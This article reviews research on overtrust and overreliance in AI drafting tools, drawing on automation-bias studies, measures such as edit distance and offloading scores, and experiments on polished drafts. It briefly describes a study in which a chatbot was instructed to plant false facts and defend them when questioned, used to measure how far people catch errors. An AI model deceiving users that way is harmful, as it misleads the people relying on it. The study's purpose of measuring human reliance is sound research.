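# Overreliance and overtrust in AI drafting tools

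## AI drafting tools, trust and reliance

An AI drafting tool is software that generates a complete or nearly complete first version of a document, such as an email, letter, essay, report or slide deck, for a person to revise. Some of these tools are separate chatbots, while others are built into programs people already write in, as Microsoft 365 Copilot is in Word, Outlook and PowerPoint. Someone is expected to read the draft, correct its mistakes and answer for the result. Overreliance occurs when that person accepts output they should have corrected or rejected. Psychologists and engineers were studying the same failure in pilots and plant operators decades before AI drafting tools existed, and most of the vocabulary for describing it comes from their work.

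Drafting with a tool usually runs in stages. The user supplies source material and a request, the tool generates a plan or outline and then a full draft, and the user reviews the draft, edits it or asks for changes. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built an experimental writing interface that follows this pattern. One click produces both a plan and a draft, and the user then judges whether the output is ready and types follow-up instructions. A person who writes from scratch decides what matters in the source, what order to put it in and how strongly to word each claim. A drafting tool makes these decisions for the user, mostly without pointing them out, so the user has to find them before being able to disagree with them. Ghosh and colleagues describe the user as having to assess whether the system took a suitable approach, as well as verify the outcome. This assessment is demanding,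 and users can easily skimp on it.

Suppose a manager has an hour to prepare a ten-slide talk for the board from a forty-page report on a scheduling system that a company tried in three regional offices. The manager uploads the report to an AI drafting tool, asks for ten slides, glances at the outline and has a finished-looking deck within a few minutes. Nine slides are accurate, but slide six presents a 12 per cent fall in overtime costs as the result for the whole trial. The report found that fall in one office and no change in the other two. The deck also omits a warning on page 31 that the successful office had hired extra staff that spring.

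The manager may believe that the deck is more accurate than it is and present slide six as it stands. Even if slide six were corrected and the deck had no errors, the manager might be unable to answer a question about the other two offices, having never read the pages about them. Building the slides by hand would have forced the manager to read at least some of those pages, though in a hurry and perhaps badly.

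### Belief and action

Trust here means a user's belief about how good the tool's output is, and overtrust means believing the output is better than it is. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as accepting, editing or rejecting it. Appropriate reliance means accepting sound output and correcting or rejecting flawed output. For example, the manager keeps the nine good slides, repairs the sixth and restores the warning. Underreliance means rejecting or needlessly reworking sound output, as when a manager throws the deck away and rebuilds all ten slides.

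The distinction between belief and action comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. In its account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. In Lee and See's words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". The definition of trust given above combines belief and attitude but still separates them from behaviour. Workload, available time and confidence in one's own ability all affect what a person does, whatever that person thinks of the machine.

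So trust and reliance can change independently. With five minutes left, the manager may doubt the overtime figure but present it anyway because there is no time to check it. If a colleague then said that the tool muddles statistics, the manager would trust it less but still leave every slide as it was. A manager who thinks the deck is excellent may still check each number because one board member always asks where the numbers come from.

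An experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka shows that people can trust an automated aid too little and still rely on it too much. *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes how 80 students worked through a simplified flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. The students estimated that about 82 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Yet on the six occasions when the instruments contradicted the aid's directive, they followed the aid 3.92 times on average. A survey of how much people trust their drafting tools would miss this kind of behaviour.

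Lee and See also distinguish several aspects of how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if a manager feels equally sure of a deck made from a two-page memo and one made from forty pages of conflicting tables. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions of a system. This is relevant to drafting tools because a tool may condense prose reliably but mishandle figures that carry qualifications. A manager who trusts the whole deck equally will then misjudge the prose or the figures.

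Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. It produces two kinds of error, which Skitka calls commission and omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary information, as in presenting slide six. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it, as in never learning of the warning on page 31.

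Anchoring is the tendency of a first version to influence later judgements and edits. A manager who spots a wrong percentage on an AI-drafted slide about overtime will probably correct the number and keep the slide, though a manager starting from the report might never have given overtime a slide. Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. This is fine for tasks such as aligning text boxes, but it becomes a problem when a manager relies on the tool to identify the main points of a forty-page report, because the manager will need to have thought them through to answer questions.

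### Origins in cockpits and control rooms

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave a classic account of the problem of leaving a person to check a machine, drawn from process industries such as chemical plants. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the result and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill and working knowledge fade without use, a loss now called deskilling when it happens because a tool has taken over the task. Bainbridge also noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for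 what the process was doing. Reading the report prepares the manager in much the same way.

Accidents kept attention on the subject. Lee and See describe how the pilots of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe the opposite case, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had sorted such failures into misuse, meaning overreliance, and disuse, meaning neglect of automation that would have helped, which often follows false alarms. They added a third category, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without considering how it affects the people doing it. Automation bias entered the literature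 in the same decade through studies of flight crews. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in flight scenarios where both kinds of error were possible, and described the bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Skitka's student experiment tested whether the aid itself caused the lapses. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students who had worked without an aid throughout missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. A second experiment, with 144 students, tested remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling people that they must verify directives, and printing "Verify" beside each directive made no difference. Training that explained the two errors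 and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Results like these support a warning from Alberdi et al. (2009) that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about causes and therefore about remedies. The term is safest as a name for an outcome, accepting output that needed correction, without implying laziness.

### From a directive to a whole draft

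Most early experiments concerned a single instruction with a right answer. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied a task closer to drafting, in which a computer could propose a whole route. Thirty airline pilots, averaging 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to replan flights around bad weather. Ten sketched their own routes while the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for a route that met them. The last ten saw a proposed route from the start. In one case the program treated an uncertain forecast as fact and proposed a poor route between two severe thunderstorm cells. Four of the ten pilots who were shown this route automatically chose it, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who could only sketch. Smith, McCoy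 and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, describe this as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but with only ten pilots in each group, a difference of four to one could easily be chance.

How the pilots reached that choice is more telling than the count. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out clearly different routes in detail, more than in either of the other groups, so they were not accepting the proposal blindly. Several found turbulence late in their own alternative and went back to the computer's route without weighing the uncertainty of the weather around it. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the route he had rejected. This looks very like anchoring, and it suggests that a reviewer can put in real effort and still end up with the machine's proposal. In another of the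 cases the proposal helped. Four of the ten sketchers chose a route that used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and none of the pilots with an automatic proposal did.

Written drafts make the problem harder, partly because they are long and take more time to check. The students in the flight task could check a directive by glancing at a gauge, but the manager has to check the slides against a forty-page report. Some choices in a draft also have no single right answer. The report can confirm whether overtime fell by 12 per cent, but not whether overtime deserves a slide, and two competent managers might disagree about that. And because a draft is usually partly right, it seldom makes sense to accept or reject it whole, so reliance has to be judged slide by slide or even clause by clause. The nine accurate slides may well make the sixth look more reliable than it is.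 Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reviewer who works only from the deck sees no sign that a warning is missing.

### The case for drafting tools

People use AI drafting tools to save time, and there is good evidence that the tools do this. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomized trial in which half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Workers who became regular users because they were given access, using it in at least half of the weeks, spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a saving of 31 per cent. The average saving across everyone who received a licence, including those who hardly used it, was 1.3 hours a week. There was suggestive evidence that regular users finished documents 5 to 25 per cent faster. Time in meetings did not change.

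The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any survey of satisfied users, but the tool summarizes email threads as well as drafting replies, so only part of the time saved on email came from drafting. Dillon and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, recorded how long people spent but never saw what they wrote, so we don't know whether the quality of the faster documents changed. The trial also ended in October 2024, and the tools have improved a good deal since.

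In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit human-written and AI-written abstracts until they were fit to submit to a conference. Other experts, who did not know the abstracts' origin, then voted to accept or reject them. Editors who had not been told the source changed the AI-written abstracts less, and reviewers accepted those abstracts about as readily as the human ones. Light editing was therefore reasonable when the draft was good, although careful changes of style still improved an AI-written abstract's chances when the editor knew its source. An abstract is only one paragraph, short enough for an expert to consider as a whole.

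Weak writers may gain the most from AI drafting tools. Hazra and colleagues note that scientists often have no formal training in writing and learn by imitating their advisers. They cite earlier experiments in which more extensive AI help improved quality and speed, particularly for less experienced writers, but also raised concerns about a weaker sense of authorship. A competent first draft can still help someone who has the facts but struggles with the prose to produce a clear report.

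Refusing to rely on a tool has drawbacks too. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their workload. The manager faces a similar trade-off. Reading the report alone would take eighty minutes at two minutes a page, and the manager has sixty. The realistic alternative to the generated deck is one built hastily from the executive summary, which would have its own errors. Accepting most of the draft is sensible, provided the manager spends some of the time saved tracing the main figures to their pages and reading the sections the board is likely to ask about.

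## How overreliance on a draft is measured

To measure how far someone over-relied on a draft, researchers need to know what was wrong with it, but nobody has a full list of the errors in an ordinary draft. Researchers therefore usually plant mistakes, called seeded errors, to see whether reviewers find them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave 77 people a chatbot set up to mislead them. In one task, participants had 15 minutes to summarize a 700-word scientific article, and the chatbot's summaries contained 11 altered facts. In another, they planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 false details planted, such as wrong admission prices. The chatbot had instructions to stand by any error that participants questioned. The researchers then calculated the share of planted errors that remained in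 the submitted text.

An error can disappear without anyone noticing it. A participant who cuts a false sentence to save space gets the same credit as one who checked the sentence against the article. In the trip task, people who never asked about an attraction never saw its false price, but that price still counted among the 20.

### Errors kept and sound text lost

The same count works for any draft that researchers can divide into items and mark as sound or flawed:

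Overreliance rate = flawed items accepted ÷ all flawed items

Underreliance rate = sound items rejected ÷ all sound items

Both are necessary, because a user who rejects every suggestion has an overreliance rate of zero but gains nothing from the tool. Suppose three people each review the same 20 suggestions, 8 flawed and 12 sound.

| User | Flawed accepted (of 8) | Sound rejected (of 12) | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Handled correctly (of 20) |
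|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 7 | 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 13 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 9 | 12.5% | 75% | 10 |
| Discerning | 2 | 1 | 25% | 8.3% | 17 |

The suspicious user scores best on overreliance alone, despite rejecting nine good suggestions. The last column is a less fair compromise than it looks because it depends heavily on how many suggestions are flawed. When few are, a careless user can score as well as a discerning one. If only 2 of the 20 were flawed and each user's rates stayed the same, the credulous user would handle about 91 per cent correctly and the discerning user 90 per cent.

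*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

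Overreliance is harder to count in documents. A researcher could score slide six of the manager's deck as one flawed item, or score the figure, its scope and its headline separately. If the draft leaves out a warning, the user has nothing to accept, so the researcher has to score whether the user put it back. To measure underreliance, the researcher needs a rule for when rewording a sound sentence is needless and when it is a matter of taste. The rates also count a misspelt name the same as a false claim to the board, unless someone assigns weights.

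### Judgements before and after advice

A manager who already believed that overtime had fallen in all three offices would have written slide six wrongly without any help. The overreliance rate treats this manager exactly like one whom the tool misled. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate the two by asking for each judgement twice. The person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and then decides again. Only cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagree enter the measures:

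Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the person switched from a wrong judgement to correct advice ÷ all times the first judgement was wrong and the advice correct

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the person kept a correct judgement against wrong advice ÷ all times the first judgement was correct and the advice wrong

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. When there are only two possible answers, 1 minus relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate of overreliance on AI mistakes that the person would have avoided alone. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

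Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was right about half of the reviews. Without explanations, RAIR was 30 per cent and RSR 72 per cent, meaning that people switched to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of the cases where switching was right and 28 per cent of those where it was wrong. These similar rates suggest that people mostly stuck to their first answer, though Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI's advice raised RAIR to 39 per cent, a borderline result (p = 0.05), while RSR, at 69 per cent, was not reliably different.

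The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only pointed to features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples apparently made people more willing to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked people to decide before they saw the AI's advice. Most of the studies had people choose among fixed answers, and they note that generated output often has no single correct version to compare with.

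More basically, it fits drafting tools poorly because the manager asked for the deck before reading the report, so there was no first judgement about overtime to record. A researcher could require one by having the manager outline the talk first, for instance, but the manager would then have to read some of the report, and the experiment would study a different way of working. (Some designers propose such a step as a remedy, which a later section discusses.) Liu and colleagues partly solved this problem in a third task. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, on the moon and in a desert, with and without a chatbot that supplied a wrong ranking. The study measured overreliance as the difference between a person's scores with and without the chatbot, which gives a baseline for each person but not for each item.

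### Comparing the draft with the finished text

Even when nobody has planted errors in a draft, a researcher can compare it with the text the user finally sent. The standard measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing "12" to "2" takes one deletion. Slide six needs " in one office" added after the overtime figure, which takes 14 insertions. Moving a 500-character paragraph to the top of a page takes the user a few seconds but can add up to 1,000 to the distance.

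*Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) uses a method from file compression that counts moved text as a small change. The algorithm divides a text into phrases, each the longest stretch that has occurred earlier. The distance is the number of extra phrases needed when the edited version is placed after the original, so a moved paragraph adds very few. Four people with accounting expertise each corrected 200 AI-written answers, using reference notes, while the researchers timed them. Editing time correlated at 0.68 with Levenshtein distance and at 0.71 with the compression measure. When the calculation also allowed for text that editors could have pasted from the notes, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.81, respectively.

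Both measures count a factual correction the same as any other change of the same length. In *MindCopilot*, Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore give more weight to factual corrections and rewrites that change the meaning than to surface changes. On logs of people revising AI suggestions, their measure had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, compared with 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

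These measures agree better with editing time, so they are better measures of effort, but they do not measure overreliance, because few edits may mean either a good draft or a careless reader. Suppose two managers each change 40 characters in a ten-slide deck, giving identical edit distances. One had a deck with a single error and found it by checking the report. The other had a deck with five errors and only tidied a heading.

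Hazra and colleagues found that editors changed AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones overall, but editors with doctorates changed the AI-written ones more. Editors were also more confident in their edits when an abstract read smoothly, though smooth prose can be wrong. Making many edits does not prove careful review either. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), some revisions left the draft's problems in place and others added new ones.

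One way to tell the two managers apart is to plant errors in the draft and count how many remain. Another is to record how they worked. In the trip task, Liu and colleagues linked high overreliance to pasting five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs at once. People with low overreliance pasted one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. These links are only suggestive, because the researchers filtered 154 clusters of behaviour down to 18 with notably high or low overreliance, then interpreted typical sequences by hand.

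### Influence without copying

Edit distance works only when the user edits the AI's draft. Someone may instead read an AI answer, close it and write their own version with the same structure and slant. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) looked for this influence in 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one analytical and one creative. Each person had an AI suggestion for only one of them. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a set of bullet points for the creative task.

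Two texts about the same story will resemble each other anyway, so Welzel and Vincent also compared the suggestion with the work of people who had never seen it and used that similarity as a baseline. They measured similarity in four ways. The simplest, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words the two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either text.

| What the measure compares | No suggestion | With suggestion | p |
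|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure (words tagged by part of speech) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

People who had seen no suggestion scored 0.642 for meaning, so a score of 0.676 would look like heavy borrowing without that baseline. The effects came mostly from the analytical task. In the creative task, only the match in tone rose significantly. Welzel and Vincent suggest that outlines may leave writers freer than complete answers do. This is plausible, but the analytical task always came with complete answers and the creative task with outlines, so the difference in task could also explain the result. They call their tests exploratory, and a p-value of 0.050 is weak evidence when there are several related measures.

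The researchers chose the term "adoption" for what they measured because the suggestions contained no errors, so taking a phrase from one was not in itself a mistake. They worry about adoption when writers do not know how much the AI has shaped their text, when an assignment calls for original reasoning, or when the result misstates what the writer thinks. Of the 37 people who reported using the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording.

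Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that shows writers how much they have adopted from AI output. The writer pastes in any AI output they consult, and bars beside the text rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less like it. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting a passage, another worked to push the bars down, and a third decided they could rely on the AI more. The trial had no comparison group and did not test whether the bars reduced errors. A writer could lower the bar for shared words by rephrasing a false claim without correcting it.

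### The work a person would have done

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, compare what a user did with an estimate of what the same job would have taken without AI. Software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a language model groups them into steps. For each step that involved an AI tool, a model writes the steps an average person would have needed instead. If the recorded work has *n* steps and the imagined version without AI has *m*, then:

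Offloading score = (*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*

The score is the fraction of steps that the tool saved. To test it, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four hours. Earlier research had found that time pressure increases reliance, so a valid measure should be higher in the one-hour group. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). The share of code that came from AI was also higher in the one-hour group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Both groups used AI in about the same number of steps, 17 and 18 on average, so counting uses of the tool would not have revealed the difference in reliance.

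A high score does not necessarily mean overreliance, so the researchers also asked each developer ten questions about how their own program worked. Among all the developers, offloading was only weakly related to poorer answers (a correlation of −0.145). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded 11 people who had offloaded a lot but still understood their programs. Five of these people said they had used the tool for features they could not have built alone, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that they were learning from it. They may have been, but the researchers chose the group after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation needs to be tested in a new study.

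The score depends on the imagined version. Human judges rated over 85 per cent of a sample of its steps at least moderately plausible, but those were programming steps. Suppose the manager took 10 steps with the drafting tool. The score is 0.75 if the alternative was to read the whole report and build the deck carefully in 40 steps, but 0.375 if it was to throw slides together from the executive summary in 16. The second alternative is the realistic one for a manager with an hour, though a model estimating what an average person would do might well produce the first. The method also misses thinking that doesn't show on the screen, which is a larger gap for a talk than for a program.

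### Answering for the text

If the manager looks up the relevant pages, fixes both faults in the deck and leaves the rest alone, the overreliance and underreliance rates are both zero. The edit distance is small, as it should be for a mostly good draft. The manager might still be unable to answer a question about the other two offices.

The ten questions that Padmakumar and colleagues asked their developers come closest to testing whether the manager could defend the deck aloud. But those questions were about how a finished program met its specifications, and a language model marked the answers. A board asks follow-up questions and raises objections nobody has prepared for. Tests of what people have learned, taken without the tool, would show whether the manager knew the facts about the other offices. To defend the deck, the manager would also have to give reasons for what is in it, including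 why overtime has a slide, even though the manager never made that decision.

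## Polished drafts and the effect of labelling them as rough

A polished slide deck used to be some evidence that its author had put time and thought into it. Matching fonts, complete sentences and a headline on every slide take time to make by hand, and few people bother until they have settled what they want to say. An AI drafting tool produces the same polish in a few minutes, whether or not anyone has thought about the content. In the manager's deck, for example, slide six is inaccurate but looks as good as the nine accurate slides.

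Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, argue that AI weakens an inference that offices depend on, that adequate work had adequate labour behind it. They analysed 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. A language model coded the transcripts and found signs in 38 per cent of them of output that hid how much labour had gone into it. In 82 per cent of those cases the worker created or allowed the false impression, and in under 6 per cent the worker resisted it. One worker, who edits AI-written reports before sending them, considered adding a grammatical error so that colleagues would know a human was involved. These are workers' own accounts, so they don't show what colleagues inferred from the work.

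Two experiments that measured readers' reactions directly had different results. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), participants read scientific texts either in the original or after about a hundred rounds of AI-to-AI retelling. Participants found the retold versions more credible, whether the original wording was cautious or assertive, and the retelling tended to make cautious wording more assertive. A hundred rounds probably exaggerate the effect of a single draft, and the extra credibility had no matching effect on what readers intended to do. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that readers rated AI versions of 48 posts almost exactly as trustworthy as the human ones, although the AI versions were about 42 per cent longer on average and had nearly twice as many paragraphs. Polish may matter more for office documents, where readers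 are used to judging how far along the work is by how finished it looks.

### One proposal in three versions

The Teamwork Lab, the research group of the workplace software company Atlassian, tested this with an office document. It recruited 950 full-time knowledge workers and analysed responses from 903 of them after removing suspicious ones. Each participant reviewed a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The researchers had planted two flaws in the proposal. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website, although the aim was to reduce requests.

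Each reviewer saw one of three versions, chosen at random. One had no AI polish. Another had corrected grammar, added formatting and business language in place of plain words, which is the kind of polish AI tools provide. The third was the polished version with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback.

| Measure | No polish | Polish | Polish, label and request |
|---|---|---|---|
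| Flagging the missing adoption plan | baseline | 22% less likely | not reported |
| Flagging the wrong success measure | baseline | 15% less likely | not reported |
| Willingness to give feedback | baseline | 18% lower | back to baseline |
| Rated the draft highly finalized | about 15% | 37% | 21% |
| Credited the author with high effort | about 38% | 64% | 69% |

The two "about" figures are calculated from Atlassian's ratios. Polish made reviewers 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft highly finalized and 1.7 times as likely to credit its author with high effort. On that basis, the label and request removed about three-quarters of the extra impression of finality. They did not correct the impression of effort, and Atlassian presents this as an advantage for the author. But the content was the same in all three versions, so the extra credit was for work that AI had done.

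Atlassian writes that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish, but it gives no figure for how many reviewers of the labelled draft found the flaws. Their willingness to criticise recovered, but a reviewer who is willing to criticise a proposal can still fail to notice that it has no adoption plan.

The missing figure matters because it would help distinguish between two plausible reasons why polish hid the flaws. Reviewers may have relaxed because the document looked finished, or the business language itself may have made the gaps harder to see. The reading times seem to favour the second explanation, because reviewers spent 62 per cent more time on the polished version and read it 31 per cent more slowly, whereas relaxed reviewers would be expected to read quickly. A label could correct the impression that a draft is finished, but it would leave the language just as hard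 to read, so a recovery in detection in the labelled group would be good evidence for the first explanation.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because Atlassian reports only relative changes in detection. "22% less likely" could mean that 39 reviewers in 100 caught the flaw instead of 50, or 16 instead of 20. With about 300 people per version, chance would be unlikely to produce the first drop but could easily produce the second. Atlassian calls the drop significant but doesn't publish a margin of error. A language model also coded the written answers, so the results depend on how well it identified reviewers' descriptions of a flaw.

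The label and the request appeared together, so the request may have caused most of the effect. Someone who holds back criticism out of politeness may need only an invitation to give it, and a fourth version with the request alone would have tested this. Politeness matters less when the reader is the tool's own user. The manager has no reason to be polite to the tool and knows that the deck took a few minutes to make. A "draft" label on the slides would help only if it made the manager read them more critically, and Atlassian has not shown that it does.

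Polish made little difference to how often managers and people aged 46 or over detected flaws, but people under 30 and entry-level staff detected them much less often in polished drafts. Experience probably helps with flaws like Atlassian's, which a reader can find by knowing what a good proposal contains. It would help less with the error on slide six, which a reader can find only by comparing the slide with the report.

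### People working on their own drafts

Hazra and colleagues gave participants a task closer to that of the tool's user. Each of the 297 editors revised and submitted three abstracts, with the research findings alongside, and earned a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted one of the three, chosen at random. The table gives the average number of characters they changed.

| Abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
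|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written | 245 | 211 |

The researchers estimated that editors changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones when the source was unlabelled. Disclosing the source shrank that gap until it was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed because editors left human-written abstracts alone more often once they knew an expert had written them. Average edits to AI-written abstracts fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance, although the paper's conclusion refers to more extensive edits. Editors who were willing to use AI for their own writing changed the AI-written abstracts much less when they knew the source.

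The editors rated the AI-written abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability, compared with 68 for the human-written ones, and they changed abstracts less when they found them more readable. This fits the idea that polish reduces the urge to revise, but it doesn't prove overreliance, because the abstracts contained no planted errors. Character counts also don't show which parts of a draft survive editing, which the next section covers.

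*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looks at what users do while the tool is still producing the work. Anthropic used its models to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether the user showed each of 11 behaviours, such as stating a goal or checking a fact. About one conversation in eight produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or code. Users gave more direction in those conversations than in the others. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask the model to explain its reasoning.

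Anthropic suggests that people may question output less when it looks finished. It also suggests that some artifacts may need less factual precision, and that users may test code or show documents to colleagues outside the chat, where Anthropic can't see it. Anthropic also groups documents with apps and code, which users can check by running them. The differences are small, and because users chose their own tasks, the comparison can't establish that a polished appearance caused any of them.

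Users who refined Claude's first answer over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as those who did not. Anthropic therefore advises people to treat the first answer as a starting point. The advice is sensible, though the figure doesn't show that refining an answer makes people question it. People who care more about the result probably refine and question more, and a longer conversation gives them more chances to ask a question.

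### Drafts that look unfinished

Designers have worried about polished drafts for much longer, because a computer can make an early idea for a building look like a final plan. Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, sent a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 replied. The questionnaire showed the same student design as an exact line plot, a shaded image and a computer-made drawing that looked like a pencil sketch. All three came from one geometric model, so the sketch was as complete as the others.

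Among those who regularly used computer-aided design (CAD), 53 per cent would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8 per cent would use it for the final presentation. To make changes, 69 per cent would draw directly on the sketch and 33 per cent on the shaded image. However, they found the exact plot clearer and easier to understand. The results suggest that appearance alone can affect whether people treat a design as open to change. But only about a third of people returned the questionnaire, which asked what they would do and did not require them to find a mistake.

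Looking rough can also make a draft less appealing. Macomber and Yang (2011), in *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, analysed 584 survey responses in which people ranked four drawings of a cube, a chair or a mobile phone. The rough sketch had the lowest average rank in every set, and people called rough sketches "messy" and "rushed". Among the shaded drawings, a clean hand sketch always ranked highest, even when it had taken seven minutes to make and the computer model had taken two hours. It seems a draft can look provisional without looking careless. The survey measured only which drawings people liked, though, and someone may dislike a rough drawing and still give useful criticism of it.

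Some designers of AI tools have taken up the idea. *Inkspire* (2025) presents a tool that shows product designers lower-resolution AI images, because earlier research had linked highly finished images to design fixation, in which a designer gets stuck on one line of thinking. Designers in *The GenUI Study* (2025), which looked at tools that generate app screens, thought low-fidelity screens suited early work better than the polished ones the tools produced by default. One possible reason, offered as a hypothesis in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI* (2026), is that polished screens draw attention to details such as colours and fonts, while rough ones let people concentrate on the main idea.

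Users do not always understand why an AI tool's output looks rough. *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (2026) describes SketchifAI, a tool that deliberately produced imperfect images so that users would keep exploring. Some participants thought the tool was behind the state of the art and took unexpected images for "technical glitches", which probably made them enjoy it less. The researchers had withheld the reason for the imperfections until the end to see how participants would react. They suggest that designers tell users why the output is rough, which a short label could do.

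The most direct evidence for written work comes from Atlassian's experiment, in which reviewers found more of the planted flaws in the unpolished proposal and needed less time. Atlassian recommends sending unpolished text when an author wants real criticism. A drafting tool could therefore give the manager plain notes to approve before it designs any slides. None of these studies tested that arrangement, and a manager in a hurry might approve the notes without reading them, because a rough appearance doesn't force anyone to stop as the required checks discussed in a later section do.

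### Checking passed on to the recipient

If the manager forwards the deck without checking it, the recipient has to check it. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularized the term "workslop" for material that creates this problem. In the definition that MacLellan (2025) quotes, workslop "masquerades as good work, but lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task". Writers at the workplace newsletter Charter, for example, received a strategy memo of about 1,200 words from a contact who mentioned that AI had been "very helpful". They spent around half an hour on a thorough response, and the contact never replied.

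The workslop figures come from an online survey of 1,150 US desk workers. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 40 per cent had received workslop from colleagues in the previous month, and that each instance took almost two hours to resolve. The researchers estimated the cost at $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as workslop and estimated their own hours, so the dollar figure is very rough. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, sells coaching it promotes as a solution.

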